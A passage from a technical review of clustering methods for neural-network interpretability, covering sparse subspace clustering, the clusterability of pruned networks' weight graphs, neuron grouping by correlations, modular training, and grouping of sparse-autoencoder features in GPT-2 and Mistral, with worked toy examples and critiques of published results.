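Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with SAE features and found matches for 259 of the 510 (50.8%). A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active, relative to the surrounding text, on at least 80% of a sample of up to 30 tokens from the cluster. Almost all the matching features were active on fewer than 5% of tokens sampled from other clusters. The match rate is hard to interpret. No SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so they used SAEs from a larger model, Pythia-70M, and this may have hidden some matches. But the three SAEs had about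 98,000 features in total, and when a cluster contains only one kind of token, a feature that simply detects that token would match it.

The clusters also seem to exist in larger models. When Gordon and colleagues rebuilt the graph from the susceptibilities of larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the same sets of tokens still had conductances well below 1, compared with about 1 for random sets. But when they searched for new clusters in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. They suggest that distances may be noisier in those models because the vectors are longer, and that larger models may respond to more patterns at once, which blurs the clusters.

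### Sparse subspace clustering

Sparse subspace clustering uses a different affinity from the graphs above, and unlike them it comes with a proof that the weights between groups are zero. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, designed it for vectors that each lie in one of several subspaces (lines, planes or their higher-dimensional equivalents through the origin). For example, photographs of one person's face under varying light lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, and photographs of another person's face lie close to a different one.

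Ordinary similarity works badly for such data. Two vectors in the same plane can be perpendicular, while vectors from different planes can be very close where the planes meet. Elhamifar and Vidal instead ask which other vectors can be combined to produce a given one:

1. Write each vector yᵢ as a weighted sum of the other vectors, yᵢ = Σⱼ cⱼᵢyⱼ, with cᵢᵢ = 0 so that no vector is used to explain itself.
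2. Among all the ways to do this, choose the one with the smallest total of absolute weights, Σⱼ|cⱼᵢ|.
3. Give the edge between i and j the weight |cᵢⱼ| + |cⱼᵢ|.
4. Apply spectral clustering to the resulting graph.

The second step looks for a sparse sum, one that uses few vectors. Finding the sum with the fewest vectors is NP-hard, but minimising the total of the absolute weights is efficient and usually gives a sparse result. The absolute values in the third step make the edge weights non-negative, as the theorem on connected components requires.

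Take three vectors in a plane, p₁ = (1, 0, 0), p₂ = (0, 1, 0) and p₃ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and two on a line outside it, q₁ = (0.8, 0, 0.6) and q₂ = (1.6, 0, 1.2). By cosine similarity, the vectors most similar to p₁ are q₁ and q₂, at 0.8, while p₁ and p₂ have a cosine of 0. The sparse sums are:

| Vector | Smallest sum |
|---|---|
| p₁ | 1.67p₃ − 1.33p₂ |
| p₂ | 1.25p₃ − 0.75p₁ |
| p₃ | 0.6p₁ + 0.8p₂ |
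| q₁ | 0.5q₂ |
| q₂ | 2q₁ |

The sum for a vector in the plane never includes q₁ or q₂, the vectors on the line, because they would add a third coordinate that no vector in the plane can cancel. They could cancel each other, but that would make the total larger. The edge weights are 2.08, 2.27 and 2.05 within the plane, 2.5 on the line, and exactly zero between the plane and the line.

### When the weights between groups are zero

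The example is a case of a general result for independent subspaces. Subspaces are independent if none of them shares a non-zero vector with the sum of all the others. We also need enough vectors in each subspace that each one is a combination of the rest. The proof is short:

1. Take a vector y in subspace S, and split its smallest sum into a part a, built from other vectors in S, and a part b, built from vectors in the other subspaces.
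2. Since b = y − a, and both y and a lie in S, b lies in S too. But b also lies in the sum of the other subspaces.
3. By independence, b must be zero, so a alone equals y.
4. Any non-zero weights used to build b could be dropped, which would give a smaller total. The sum was already the smallest, so there were none.

Independence is a strong condition, because the dimensions of the subspaces can't add up to more than the dimension of the whole space. Elhamifar and Vidal also prove exactness for some subspaces that aren't independent. In that case, b may be a non-zero vector that S shares with the sum of the other subspaces. The result still holds if every such vector has a smaller total when built from the available vectors in S than from those in the other subspaces, because we could then build b from S instead and reduce the total.

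The earlier toy example satisfies this condition. Its directions for contracts (1, 0), Tuesday (0.6, 0.8) and Wednesday (0, 1) can't be independent, because they are three lines in a two-dimensional space. Suppose we have two texts about each property alone, and scale all six activation vectors to length 1. Each Tuesday vector equals 1 times the other Tuesday vector, so the coefficients total 1. It also equals 0.6 times a contract vector plus 0.8 times a Wednesday vector, but those coefficients total 1.4. The method uses only the first sum because it has the smaller total, so the graph has exactly three components.

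Elhamifar and Vidal extended the method to noisy data, but noise moves vectors out of their subspaces, so the short proof no longer applies. Real activations would be noisy in this sense even if the subspace description were otherwise right.

### When a subspace's own graph splits

Besides having zero weights between subspaces, the vectors within each subspace must form a connected graph, or there will be more components than subspaces. Sparsity makes this harder to achieve, since it makes each vector connect to as few others as possible.

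Duplicate vectors can easily make this fail. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and each of the three vectors in the plane appears twice. A weighted sum with a total weight of 1 can have length 1 only if every vector in it lies on the same line. The way to build p₁ with the smallest total weight is therefore to use its copy, with a weight of 1, and likewise for p₂ and p₃. The plane's graph then splits into three pairs. This could easily happen with activations, because web text contains many repeated passages.

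With the line, the graph has four components. If we ask for two groups, there are more components than clusters, the same problem as with isolated nodes, and k-means may group one pair from the plane with the line. If we ask for four groups, none of them mixes the subspaces, but the plane is split into three groups.

Removing exact duplicates prevents this failure. Elhamifar and Vidal also propose adding a term to the minimisation that encourages more connections within each subspace.

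### Activations with several parts

Sparse subspace clustering assumes that each vector belongs to one subspace, but an activation vector in a language model usually combines several properties of the text. Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points from a few low-dimensional surfaces, each contained in its own subspace. They call it superposition when the dimensions of these subspaces add up to more than the dimension of the activation space. In that case the subspaces can't be independent, so the short proof doesn't apply even to texts that involve only one of them. The weaker condition may still cover those texts, as the three lines show, but it can't cover texts that involve several subspaces.

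Suppose we add the sentence about signing a contract on Tuesday to the six toy texts. Its activation vector, scaled to length 1 like the others, is about (0.96, 0.29). The combination that reproduces it with the smallest sum of coefficients is 0.74 times a contract vector plus 0.37 times a Tuesday vector, for a total of about 1.1. Using Wednesday instead gives 1.25. Each of the six original vectors still uses only its copy, with a total of 1. The method has found the right parts, but the new node has edges to both groups, so only two components remain, and one contains both the contract texts and the Tuesday texts. The new sentence has no correct group because it belongs equally to both.

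If every text combines properties, the groups can disappear altogether. Suppose each text is about either a contract or a recipe, and mentions either Tuesday or Wednesday. Give each of the four properties its own perpendicular direction, so that there is no interference at all:

| Text | Activation |
|---|---|
| Contract, Tuesday | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| Contract, Wednesday | (1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Recipe, Tuesday | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
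| Recipe, Wednesday | (0, 1, 0, 1) |

The first vector equals the second plus the third minus the fourth, and no other combination of the three gives it. The same pattern holds for the other vectors, so sparse subspace clustering gives every pair an edge of weight 2. The Laplacian has eigenvalues 0, 8, 8 and 8, and the graph contains no information about topics or days.

Cosine similarity does better, but it leaves more than one way to split the texts into two groups. Texts that share a topic or a day have a cosine of 0.5, and texts that share neither have 0. The eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1 and 2. One eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 separates contracts from recipes, and another separates Tuesday from Wednesday. A solver can return either of them or any mixture, so the resulting two groups are arbitrary.

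Doubling the topic parts changes the first text to (2, 0, 1, 0). The cosine is then 0.8 for texts with the same topic and 0.2 for texts with the same day, and the eigenvalues are 0, 0.4, 1.6 and 2. The largest jump comes after the second eigenvalue, and the second eigenvector separates the topics without error. This result is excellent by the usual checks, but it leaves out the days, which appear only in the third eigenvector. A clear eigengap may therefore mean only that one property is stronger than the rest, not that each input has a single label.

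Real activations have many more parts, as the feature counts from Claude 3 Sonnet suggest. Gordon and colleagues raise the same concern about their comparison with SAEs, since several features usually fire on a token while their method puts it in at most one cluster. El Bouchattaoui (2025), in *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data*, found a similar limitation when using sparse sums to group the output variables of a generative model by the hidden causes they share. El Bouchattaoui proves that the sums stay within the correct subspaces when the groups don't overlap, but proves only bounds on the number of misclassified variables when they do.

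More clusters would eventually separate every combination of properties, but there are too many combinations. For example, 20 topics and 7 days are only 27 properties, but they make 140 kinds of text. Building each activation from a dictionary of directions, as an SAE does, is more compact than building it from other activations, and each input can then have several labels.

This approach also has an exactness condition. Suppose k dictionary directions span the subspace containing a surface, and the absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary is less than 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a plane. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised sparse decoder can then rebuild every point on the surface closely from those k directions, if the reconstruction error is small enough. But in the SAEs they trained on Llama 3.1 8B, reconstructions kept improving well after the number of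 features had passed the dimension of the subspace, so each concept was spread over a larger and partly redundant set of features.

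## Grouping neurons by their weights and correlations

A network's neurons form a graph, connected by weights. Researchers can cluster this graph without running any data through the model, or they can cluster a graph built from the correlations between neurons' activity. Either way, they hope to find groups that each do a separate part of the network's computation.

*Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) described each hidden neuron by its correlations with the network's inputs and outputs, then arranged the neurons in a tree of nested groups. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) applied spectral clustering to the network's weights. It replaced a first version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020).

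### The weight graph

Filan and colleagues mostly studied multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. Each neuron, including the input pixels and the outputs, is a node in a graph. An edge between two neurons in adjacent layers has a weight equal to the absolute value of the network weight connecting them. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node is a channel (the output of one filter), and an edge's weight is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights that link the two channels.

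Taking absolute values makes every edge non-negative, as the theorem on connected components requires. It also discards the sign, so a neuron that strongly suppresses another is linked to it as closely as one that strongly excites it. The edges measure how strongly two neurons are connected rather than how alike they are, so two identical neurons in the same layer have no edge between them and can be grouped only through their neighbours in other layers.

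A dense trained network forms a single connected component, because training almost never leaves a weight at exactly zero and so each neuron has an edge to every neuron in the adjacent layers. The Laplacian then has only one zero eigenvalue, and the theorem puts every neuron in the same group.

Large exact components would also conflict with most networks' tasks. If an output depends on an input, a path of non-zero weights must connect them, so a weight graph with two components, each containing inputs and outputs, describes two separate networks that share no information. A digit classifier has to combine pixels from all over the image, so we should expect its weight graph to have one main component whatever the training method.

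### Comparison with shuffled weights

For their main experiment, Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). They then pruned the networks by gradually setting 90% of the weights to zero. They divided each graph into 12 groups with the normalised Laplacian and computed the normalised cut, which is the share of each group's edge weight that leads outside the group, summed over all 12 groups. Twelve random groups of equal volume would have a cut of about 11, and spectral clustering gave 10.2 to 10.4 for untrained networks.

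A low cut might mean only that a network has a few large weights and many small ones. So Filan and colleagues also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times, clustered each shuffled copy, and compared the cuts. These are their averages for five MNIST networks per row:

| Training | Normalised cut | Average cut of shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 |
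| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Pruning and L2 penalty | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Pruning and L1 penalty | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |

Dropout switches off random neurons during training. The L2 and L1 penalties discourage large weights by adding up their squares or their absolute values.

Pruning and dropout both lower the cut, and the difference from the shuffled copies is small but very unlikely to be chance. With pruning alone, the average group sends 74% of its edge weight outside, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. With dropout as well, the figures are 70% and 77%. The 2020 version described its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense", which also fits these results.

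The row for the L1 penalty shows a weakness of the baseline. Shuffling preserves a layer's set of weights but spreads the large ones evenly over its neurons. If training has concentrated the large weights on a few neurons, shuffling may break the network into many small, nearly separate pieces, which would explain the shuffled copies' very low cut of 2.72. A network can therefore differ from its shuffled copies because its neurons have uneven degrees, whether or not it has groups.

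The results also depend on the number of groups and the type of network. With 4, 7 or 10 groups, Filan and colleagues got results similar to those for 12. With two groups, none of 40 pruned networks was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies. Small convolutional networks were usually no more clusterable than their shuffled copies, and pruning didn't help. VGG, a larger convolutional design, was reliably more clusterable than its shuffled copies when trained on CIFAR-10's small photographs, but only with both pruning and dropout. In the 2020 version, five of ten perceptrons trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout were less clusterable than all of their shuffled copies.

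Filan and colleagues also tested six published networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each had a lower cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies, but the cuts were only about 1% to 7% below the copies' average.

### Where the clustering comes from

Clusterability seems to come from learning rather than from training alone. When Filan and colleagues trained perceptrons on random images that the networks could not learn, the pruned networks were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies. When they used only 3,000 random images, few enough for a network without dropout to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than every shuffled copy.

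The arrangement of the non-zero weights matters as well as the pattern of zeros. Filan and colleagues shuffled only the non-zero weights of some pruned networks, leaving the zeros in place. The original networks still had lower cuts than the shuffled copies.

Two other experiments tested whether the groups reflect separate tasks. In the first, each image showed two digits side by side, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum. A separate set of neurons could process each half. After pruning, these networks had an average cut 0.72 below that of their shuffled copies. The difference was only 0.11 for networks that were shown two digits of the same class and had to name that class. With pictures of clothing, the two differences were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.35. In the second experiment, Filan and colleagues mixed digits with images of vertical lines, expecting separate regions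 to handle the two kinds. The cuts fell between those of networks trained on digits alone and on lines alone, so the mixture did not produce extra structure.

### Isolated neurons and near-zero cuts

Pruning can remove all of a neuron's connections, leaving it isolated in the graph. Filan and colleagues dropped such neurons before clustering, which avoids the extra zero eigenvalues and division by zero they would cause.

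They did not report how many components the remaining graphs had, but the cuts limit the number. Each group contributes at most 1 to the sum, so in a network with a cut of 8.35, at most three of the 12 groups could have had no edges to other groups. The graphs also kept many edges. After 90% pruning, a neuron in the middle layers has about 51 of its 512 connections left, whereas a random graph with 1,818 nodes, the size of these networks, is usually connected once its nodes average about 7.5 edges.

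Some networks trained with the L2 penalty nearly had exact components. Their cuts were near zero because, as far as Filan and colleagues could tell, small groups of neurons were effectively disconnected from the rest. With 12 groups, this probably means up to eleven small groups and one group with nearly all the other neurons. Filan and colleagues judged that such cuts misrepresented the bulk of the network, so they retrained until the cut was well above zero. That was sensible, but it means their L2 results exclude the networks that came closest to satisfying the theorem. In those networks, exact grouping would have separated the small disconnected groups and left the part that does the computation undivided.

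### Tests of local specialisation

A low cut doesn't show that a group of neurons has a distinct function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested for this by comparing groups with random sets of neurons. They built graphs from weights and from the squared rank correlations between neurons' activity. Squaring makes the correlations non-negative. Correlations measured on real data are almost never exactly zero, so these graphs are connected too. For each kind of graph, they clustered either the whole network at once or one layer at a time together with its neighbouring layers.

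Groups from the whole network could span several layers, so Hod and colleagues split them by layer. They compared each piece with 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer, using four tests:

- Importance: how much accuracy the network loses when the group is deleted.
- Class range: how unevenly that loss falls on different classes. A group that serves one class should harm mainly that class.
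- Visualisation score: how strongly a single image, optimised for the purpose, can activate the whole group.
- Output entropy: how undecided the network is about the class of that image. Low entropy suggests that the group serves one class.

Each test covered five types of network and four ways of clustering, which makes 20 combinations:

| Test | Combinations with unusually many high-scoring groups | Combinations where the average group beat random sets |
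|---|---|---|
| Importance | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Class range | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Visualisation score | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Output entropy | 4 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

The two results for importance are compatible if a few groups matter a lot and most matter little. In VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10, for example, deleting a typical group found in the whole-network weight graph did roughly half as much damage as deleting a random set of neurons, even though unusually many groups ranked among the most damaging. Clustering can therefore help researchers find groups worth inspecting, but a typical group isn't important to the network.

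The groups also did not correspond to classes. In every combination, the average group was less specialised than random sets, as measured by class range. The visualisation scores suggest that neurons in a group often respond to related visual patterns, which several classes may share. The average score was usually less than 20% higher than for random sets, but it was about twice as high for correlation groups in the CIFAR-10 networks. Groups in the small convolutional networks showed no clear advantage on this test.

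The paired-digit task gave a clearer result because its structure is known. Hod and colleagues clustered the neurons in the first hidden layer and made a picture of the pixels each group responded to. Almost all the groups they showed responded mainly to one half of the image, much more so than random sets did.

Redundancy could explain part of these results. If a layer contains several near-copies of a neuron, clustering will probably put them together. One image can then activate them all, and deleting them all removes information that would survive the deletion of a random set of neurons. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy isn't the whole explanation, because correlation graphs should find copies more easily than weight graphs but did not score reliably higher. They also retrained the CIFAR-10 networks without dropout or the L2 penalty, which should reduce redundancy, and report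 that many scores rose. But the paper gives identical numbers for these networks in the deletion and visualisation tests, so one set is presumably a copying error.

### Upstream and downstream groups

Two neurons can be similar because the same inputs activate them, or because they have the same effect on the output. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compares these two kinds of similarity in 249 perceptrons trained on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Its "upstream" measures are the covariance of two neurons' activity and how similarly the neurons react to small changes in the input. Its "downstream" measures are how similarly two neurons affect the outputs, and how much one neuron's effect on the loss depends on the other's activity. The paper uses raw and normalised versions of all four measures.

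Lange and colleagues looked for the division with the highest modularity score instead of using the Laplacian. Modularity is the share of edge weight inside groups minus the share expected from the nodes' degrees. They used eigenvectors of a related matrix to get a starting point, then moved neurons between groups in a random search. This usually gave two to six groups per layer.

Different upstream measures mostly gave similar groups, and so did different downstream measures. But upstream and downstream groups had little in common, even within the same layer of the same network. Upstream measures agreed only in trained networks, while much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained ones. Agreement between two measures is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned the groups.

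Lange and colleagues expected dropout to lower the modularity score, but it raised the score more than either weight penalty did. The number of groups hardly changed, but neurons within a group became near-copies of one another. They suggest that this may also explain why dropout makes weights more clusterable. If so, the most striking result of the shuffling experiments would be a sign of redundancy more than of separate functions.

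They did not compare their groups with weight-based ones, and they say it is unclear how the two are related. The relationship can't be determined from the scores from Hod and colleagues, because two divisions can do equally well on a test and still contain different neurons.

A network's weights may not favour grouping neurons by upstream similarity over grouping them by downstream similarity. One invented example has two inputs, left and right, two outputs, X and Y, and four hidden neurons, one for each path from an input to an output. Upstream similarity pairs the two neurons that receive the left input, while downstream similarity pairs the two that feed X. If all eight connections have weight 1, the weight graph is a ring of eight nodes. The second and third eigenvalues of its normalised Laplacian are both 0.29, so the choice between the two groupings is arbitrary.

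Suppose these neurons use ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights then leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Doing this to all four neurons changes the two eigenvalues to 0.11 and 0.55, and the second eigenvector now groups the neurons by shared input. Halving the incoming weights and biases and doubling the outgoing weights instead groups them by shared output. The grouping can therefore depend on how each neuron's weights are scaled, even when the network computes the same function.

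The inputs that activate a group may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of deleting or amplifying it. The same is true of the SAE features for "the" and "whose", which fire in different contexts but probably have the same effect. Researchers need upstream groups to study what a model recognises and downstream groups to change its behaviour.

### Training for separate blocks

Since ordinary training leaves strong links between groups, some researchers have changed the training to weaken them. Filan and colleagues did this most directly, by adding low eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian to the training loss. If the first k eigenvalues reached zero, the graph would have k exact components. The method works with ordinary training because an eigenvalue's derivative with respect to the matrix is uu′, where u is its unit eigenvector, as long as no other eigenvalue equals it. They also rescaled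 each neuron's weights to a standard size, so that the changes in scale described above could not create the appearance of groups.

They penalised the second, third and fourth eigenvalues in small networks trained on digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. Without pruning, the cut fell from 10.02 to 8.93 and test accuracy stayed at about 96%. With pruning, the cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, but accuracy also fell, from 93.4% to 89.6%. On average, 46% of a group's edge weight still went outside the group, so the groups were far from exact components.

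A method that needs less computation worked better. Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten random labels, multiplied the initial weights between neurons with different labels by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same label by 4.6, then trained the network as usual. On MNIST, the cut after pruning was 5.75, compared with 8.88 for ordinary networks, and accuracy hardly changed (98.3% and 98.4%). Because the labels were random, the low cut may partly be left over from the starting weights. Neither this method nor the eigenvalue penalty has been shown to help interpretability, and the labelling method largely failed on convolutional networks.

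Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced Brain-Inspired Modular Training, which gives each neuron a position in space and penalises connections between distant neurons. Without positions, reordering the neurons in a layer changes neither the loss nor common penalties. On many simple tasks, including symbolic formulas and small algorithmic problems, the method produced modular networks whose structure people could read. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) considers the risk that the added structure distorts a network and makes its working parts harder to find.

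Finding modules may also take a lot of data. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) describes a penalty motivated by noise that grows with the signal. On tasks with D separate parts, networks trained with this penalty developed modular connections, which appear as an eigengap after the D-th eigenvalue, while networks trained without it did not. But the number of training examples needed grew exponentially with D, which is a serious obstacle for language models because they presumably have many parts.

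Dividing a network into clearer blocks doesn't guarantee that each block has a clearer function either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) summarises two studies of this. Golechha and colleagues (2025) trained convolutional networks to be more clusterable. The circuit for each class, meaning the neurons needed to recognise it, became smaller, but the clusters didn't become more specialised for particular classes. Béna and Goodman studied toy networks with built-in modules and found that the modules specialised only when they were almost completely separate.

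Zhang's own experiments tested whether pruning a large trained model is a useful shortcut. The main model was DeiT-III, an image classifier with the transformer design that language models also use. For each of its 12 perceptron blocks, Zhang followed Filan and colleagues' method with 12 groups and subtracted the cut from the average for shuffled copies:

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Cut below shuffled copies | Average circuit size |
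|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0.27 | 15.0% of nodes |
| 70% | 80.4% | 0.54 | 15.8% |
| 90% | 61.5% | 1.03 | 15.8% |

Part of the rise in the third column comes from the pattern of zeros. When Zhang shuffled only the nonzero weights and left the zeros in place, the figure at 70% fell from 0.54 to 0.33. About 40% of the groups in the pruned models each contained less than 1% of a block's nodes, and together these groups held at most 1.5% of the nodes.

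The last column gives the average size of the circuits for 100 classes. A circuit is a set of nodes that roughly reproduces the model's decisions about one class when every other node is fixed at its average activation. The circuits seem to contain what the classes depend on. In a model that Zhang pruned by 70% without retraining, restoring the removed weights inside each class's original circuit undid 93% of the total damage, while restoring the same number elsewhere undid at most 42%. Pruning made the weights more modular but the circuits slightly larger, so a low normalised cut is not evidence that a model's decisions have become simpler.

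Training with sparse weights from the start has given better results. Zhang cites work by Gao and colleagues (2026), who held most weights at zero while training small language models. When the next token was easy to predict, these models needed circuits with about a sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models with the same training loss. The method doesn't force the nonzero weights into separate blocks, so the whole graph can still be connected. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tries to explain each nonzero weight on its own, without first choosing a behaviour to study or dividing the model into groups.

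## Grouping sparse-autoencoder features by direction

SAE features don't have to follow the boundaries between neurons, so researchers also group the features, most often by comparing their decoder directions. In May 2024, Engels and colleagues argued why this should work while looking for concepts that a language model represents in two or more dimensions, such as the days of the week arranged in a circle.

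### Why one concept may need many features

Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional representation reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude might vary independently, while dog breeds that each have their own direction would never occur together. A circle is irreducible, because its two coordinates depend on each other and no straight line contains a large share of its points.

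Their argument for clustering has four steps:

1. Two features could span the plane of a circle, but both would have to fire for most points.
2. The sparsity penalty discourages this, so a large SAE will probably learn many features around the circle, each covering a short arc.
3. Neighbouring features then have high cosines.
4. If we delete all edges below a threshold T, the edges between neighbours survive, and the circle's features form one connected component.

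Features on opposite sides of a circle have a cosine of −1, so the group is connected only through chains of neighbours. The SAE therefore has to learn enough features for neighbours to have a cosine above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, seven evenly spaced features stay connected because neighbours have a cosine of 0.62, but five are separated because neighbours have a cosine of only 0.31.

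Engels and colleagues add that the spaces spanned by different components are approximately T-orthogonal "by construction", meaning that no direction in one has a cosine much above T with any direction in another. Low cosines between features in different components don't guarantee this. For example, suppose one pair of features is (0.95, 0.32, 0) and (0.95, −0.32, 0), and another is (0, 0.32, 0.95) and (0, −0.32, 0.95). The cosine is 0.8 within each pair and at most 0.1 between pairs, so a threshold of 0.5 puts the two pairs in separate components. But each pair spans a plane, and both planes contain (0, 1, 0), so even exact components can span spaces that overlap.

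### The two-circle test

Engels and colleagues first tried clustering on artificial data with a known answer. They placed two circles in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space, drew each data point from either circle with equal probability, and trained an SAE with 64 features on the points. The features that stayed alive lay almost exactly in one plane or the other, and spectral clustering with two groups sorted them by plane without error. Reconstructing the points from one group of features at a time recovered each circle almost exactly.

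For this test they used spectral clustering with angular similarity as the affinity, but they don't give its formula. The reference article *Cosine similarity* gives two versions. For two vectors at an angle θ, the similarity is 1 − θ/180° if vectors can have negative entries and 1 − θ/90° if all entries are positive. NIST, the US standards agency, multiplies the angle by an adjustable constant, which covers both cases.

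The difference matters because perpendicular directions have a similarity of 0.5 under 1 − θ/180° and 0 under 1 − θ/90°. Decoder directions have negative entries, so 1 − θ/180° is the natural choice. Michaud, a co-author of both papers, also used it for the token gradients described earlier. As with those gradients, 1 − θ/180° gives nearly every pair an edge, so the graph has a single component.

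However, 1 − θ/180° is hard to reconcile with the success of the two-circle test. Suppose each plane has four features, at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. Opposite features have a similarity of 0, and perpendicular features have a similarity of 0.5 whether or not they lie in the same plane, so the graph doesn't show which features share a plane.

Adding more features doesn't fix this. With 12 evenly spaced features in each plane, the eigenvector that separates the planes has a Laplacian eigenvalue of 12. Four other eigenvectors, which cut a circle in half, have a smaller eigenvalue of about 9.5. They come first, so spectral clustering into two groups would cut through the circles.

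An affinity that gave perpendicular directions a weight of zero would explain the reported result. Replacing the negative values of 1 − θ/90° with zero would do this, as would measuring the angle between lines and ignoring which way the features point. Each plane would then be an exact component, provided it had enough features. If perpendicular directions had a nonzero weight, the toy SAE's features must have been spread very unevenly around the circles.

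### A thousand groups in GPT-2

Engels and colleagues next applied spectral clustering to about 25,000 features from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, again with angular similarity. They asked for 1,000 groups, or about 25 features per group, and inspected roughly 500 of the groups by hand. The most interesting groups they found were circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century.

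They also ranked all 1,000 groups automatically. One score measured how strongly the coordinates of a group's activations depend on each other, and another measured how many activations fit within a narrow band. When they combined the scores by multiplication, weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. A different combination moved months down to 105th. The ranking narrows the search, but someone still has to look at many groups.

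Choosing 1,000 groups creates a mathematical difficulty because GPT-2 small's activations have only 768 dimensions. A table of cosines between features therefore has at most 768 non-zero eigenvalues, however many features it covers. With the formula 1 − θ/180°, the similarity is 0.5 plus the cosine divided by π, plus small corrections that matter only for close pairs. The constant and the cosines together account for at most 769 dimensions, so at least 231 of the 1,000 eigenvector dimensions would depend only on the small corrections and on differences in degree. The groups could still be good, since the corrections raise the similarity of close neighbours, but this is another reason not to read 1,000 as the number of groups in the model.

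### Exact components in Mistral 7B

The Mistral 7B SAE had 65,536 features, so a full similarity table would have about 4.3 billion entries, and Engels and colleagues found it difficult to run spectral clustering on all the features at once. They instead used the components of the two-nearest-neighbour graph described at the start, with a threshold of 0.5. On layer 8 this gave about 2,700 groups of between 2 and 1,000 features. They inspected roughly 2,000 of these groups and found the circles for weekdays and months again, but no other group that was obviously interesting and clearly irreducible.

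These groups are exact components, so anyone who builds the same graph will get the same groups. They differ slightly from the groups in the original argument, which started from all pairs, because features in different Mistral groups can have cosines above 0.5. For example, suppose two sets of three features have cosines of 0.9 within each set and 0.55 between sets. Each feature's two nearest neighbours are in its own set, so the Mistral procedure returns two groups, while a threshold of 0.5 on all pairs returns one.

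To test how much the settings mattered, Engels and colleagues varied the number of neighbours and the threshold. At each setting, they found the component most similar to their weekday group by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared members divided by the number of distinct members in the two groups. The number of neighbours had little effect. The threshold mattered much more, since the weekday group was identifiable only in the middle of the range. At the extremes, the features either merged into one giant component or separated into single features. They describe the middle range as "reasonably stable". However, they compared every result with the group they had found at a threshold of 0.5, so the sweep measures how well that group persists across settings, not whether it has the right members.

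For a graph of all pairs, we can calculate the exact range of thresholds that isolate a group. Let b be the highest cosine between a member of the group and an outsider, and let a be the highest threshold at which the group's own edges still connect it. The group is a component at any threshold above b and up to a. If b is at least as high as a, no threshold isolates it. In the earlier toy example, Tuesday and Wednesday have b = 0.6 and a = 0.8, so a threshold of 0.7 isolates them.

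If one group appears only at thresholds between 0.4 and 0.5 and another only between 0.6 and 0.7, no single threshold finds both. The components are exact for the thresholded graph, but the researcher still chooses the threshold, and one that isolates weekdays may merge or split other concepts.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests the idea that many features share few dimensions. It groups GPT-2 features by spectral clustering and Mistral features by components at a threshold of 0.5, keeping groups with more than three members. It then counts each group's dimensions as the number of principal components (the directions of greatest variation) needed to capture 80% of the group's variance. The median ratio of features to dimensions was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral.

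These ratios suggest some redundancy, but even unrelated features would give a ratio above 1. Six perpendicular features vary equally around their average in five dimensions, and four of these capture 80% of the variance, which gives a ratio of 1.5. Ten perpendicular features give 1.25. The Mistral median is only slightly higher. Seven features spread evenly around a circle would give 3.5.

### Why an uncut cosine graph is connected

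Even unrelated directions almost never have a cosine of exactly zero. The squared cosines between a unit vector and 4,096 perpendicular axes sum to 1, so they average 1/4,096. The cosine between two random directions in Mistral's 4,096-dimensional activation space therefore typically has a magnitude of about 1/64, or 0.016. If we discard the negative cosines, which are about half of the total, each of 65,536 random directions still has edges to roughly 32,000 others, and the graph is almost certainly connected.

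The small overlaps also add up. A feature in a group of ten, with a cosine of 0.6 to each of the other nine, has a total edge weight of 5.4 within its group. Its positive random overlaps with features outside the group total about 408, so almost 99% of its edge weight is to those features. Because this background is so even, it hides the eigengap more than it changes the eigenvectors, as with the token gradients.

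A modest cosine threshold removes the edges that come from random overlap. A graph of random directions would stay connected up to a threshold of about 0.056, and the largest cosine among all two billion pairs would be about 0.1. Random overlap therefore can't explain an edge above 0.5 in Mistral, although the two features it connects don't necessarily share a concept.

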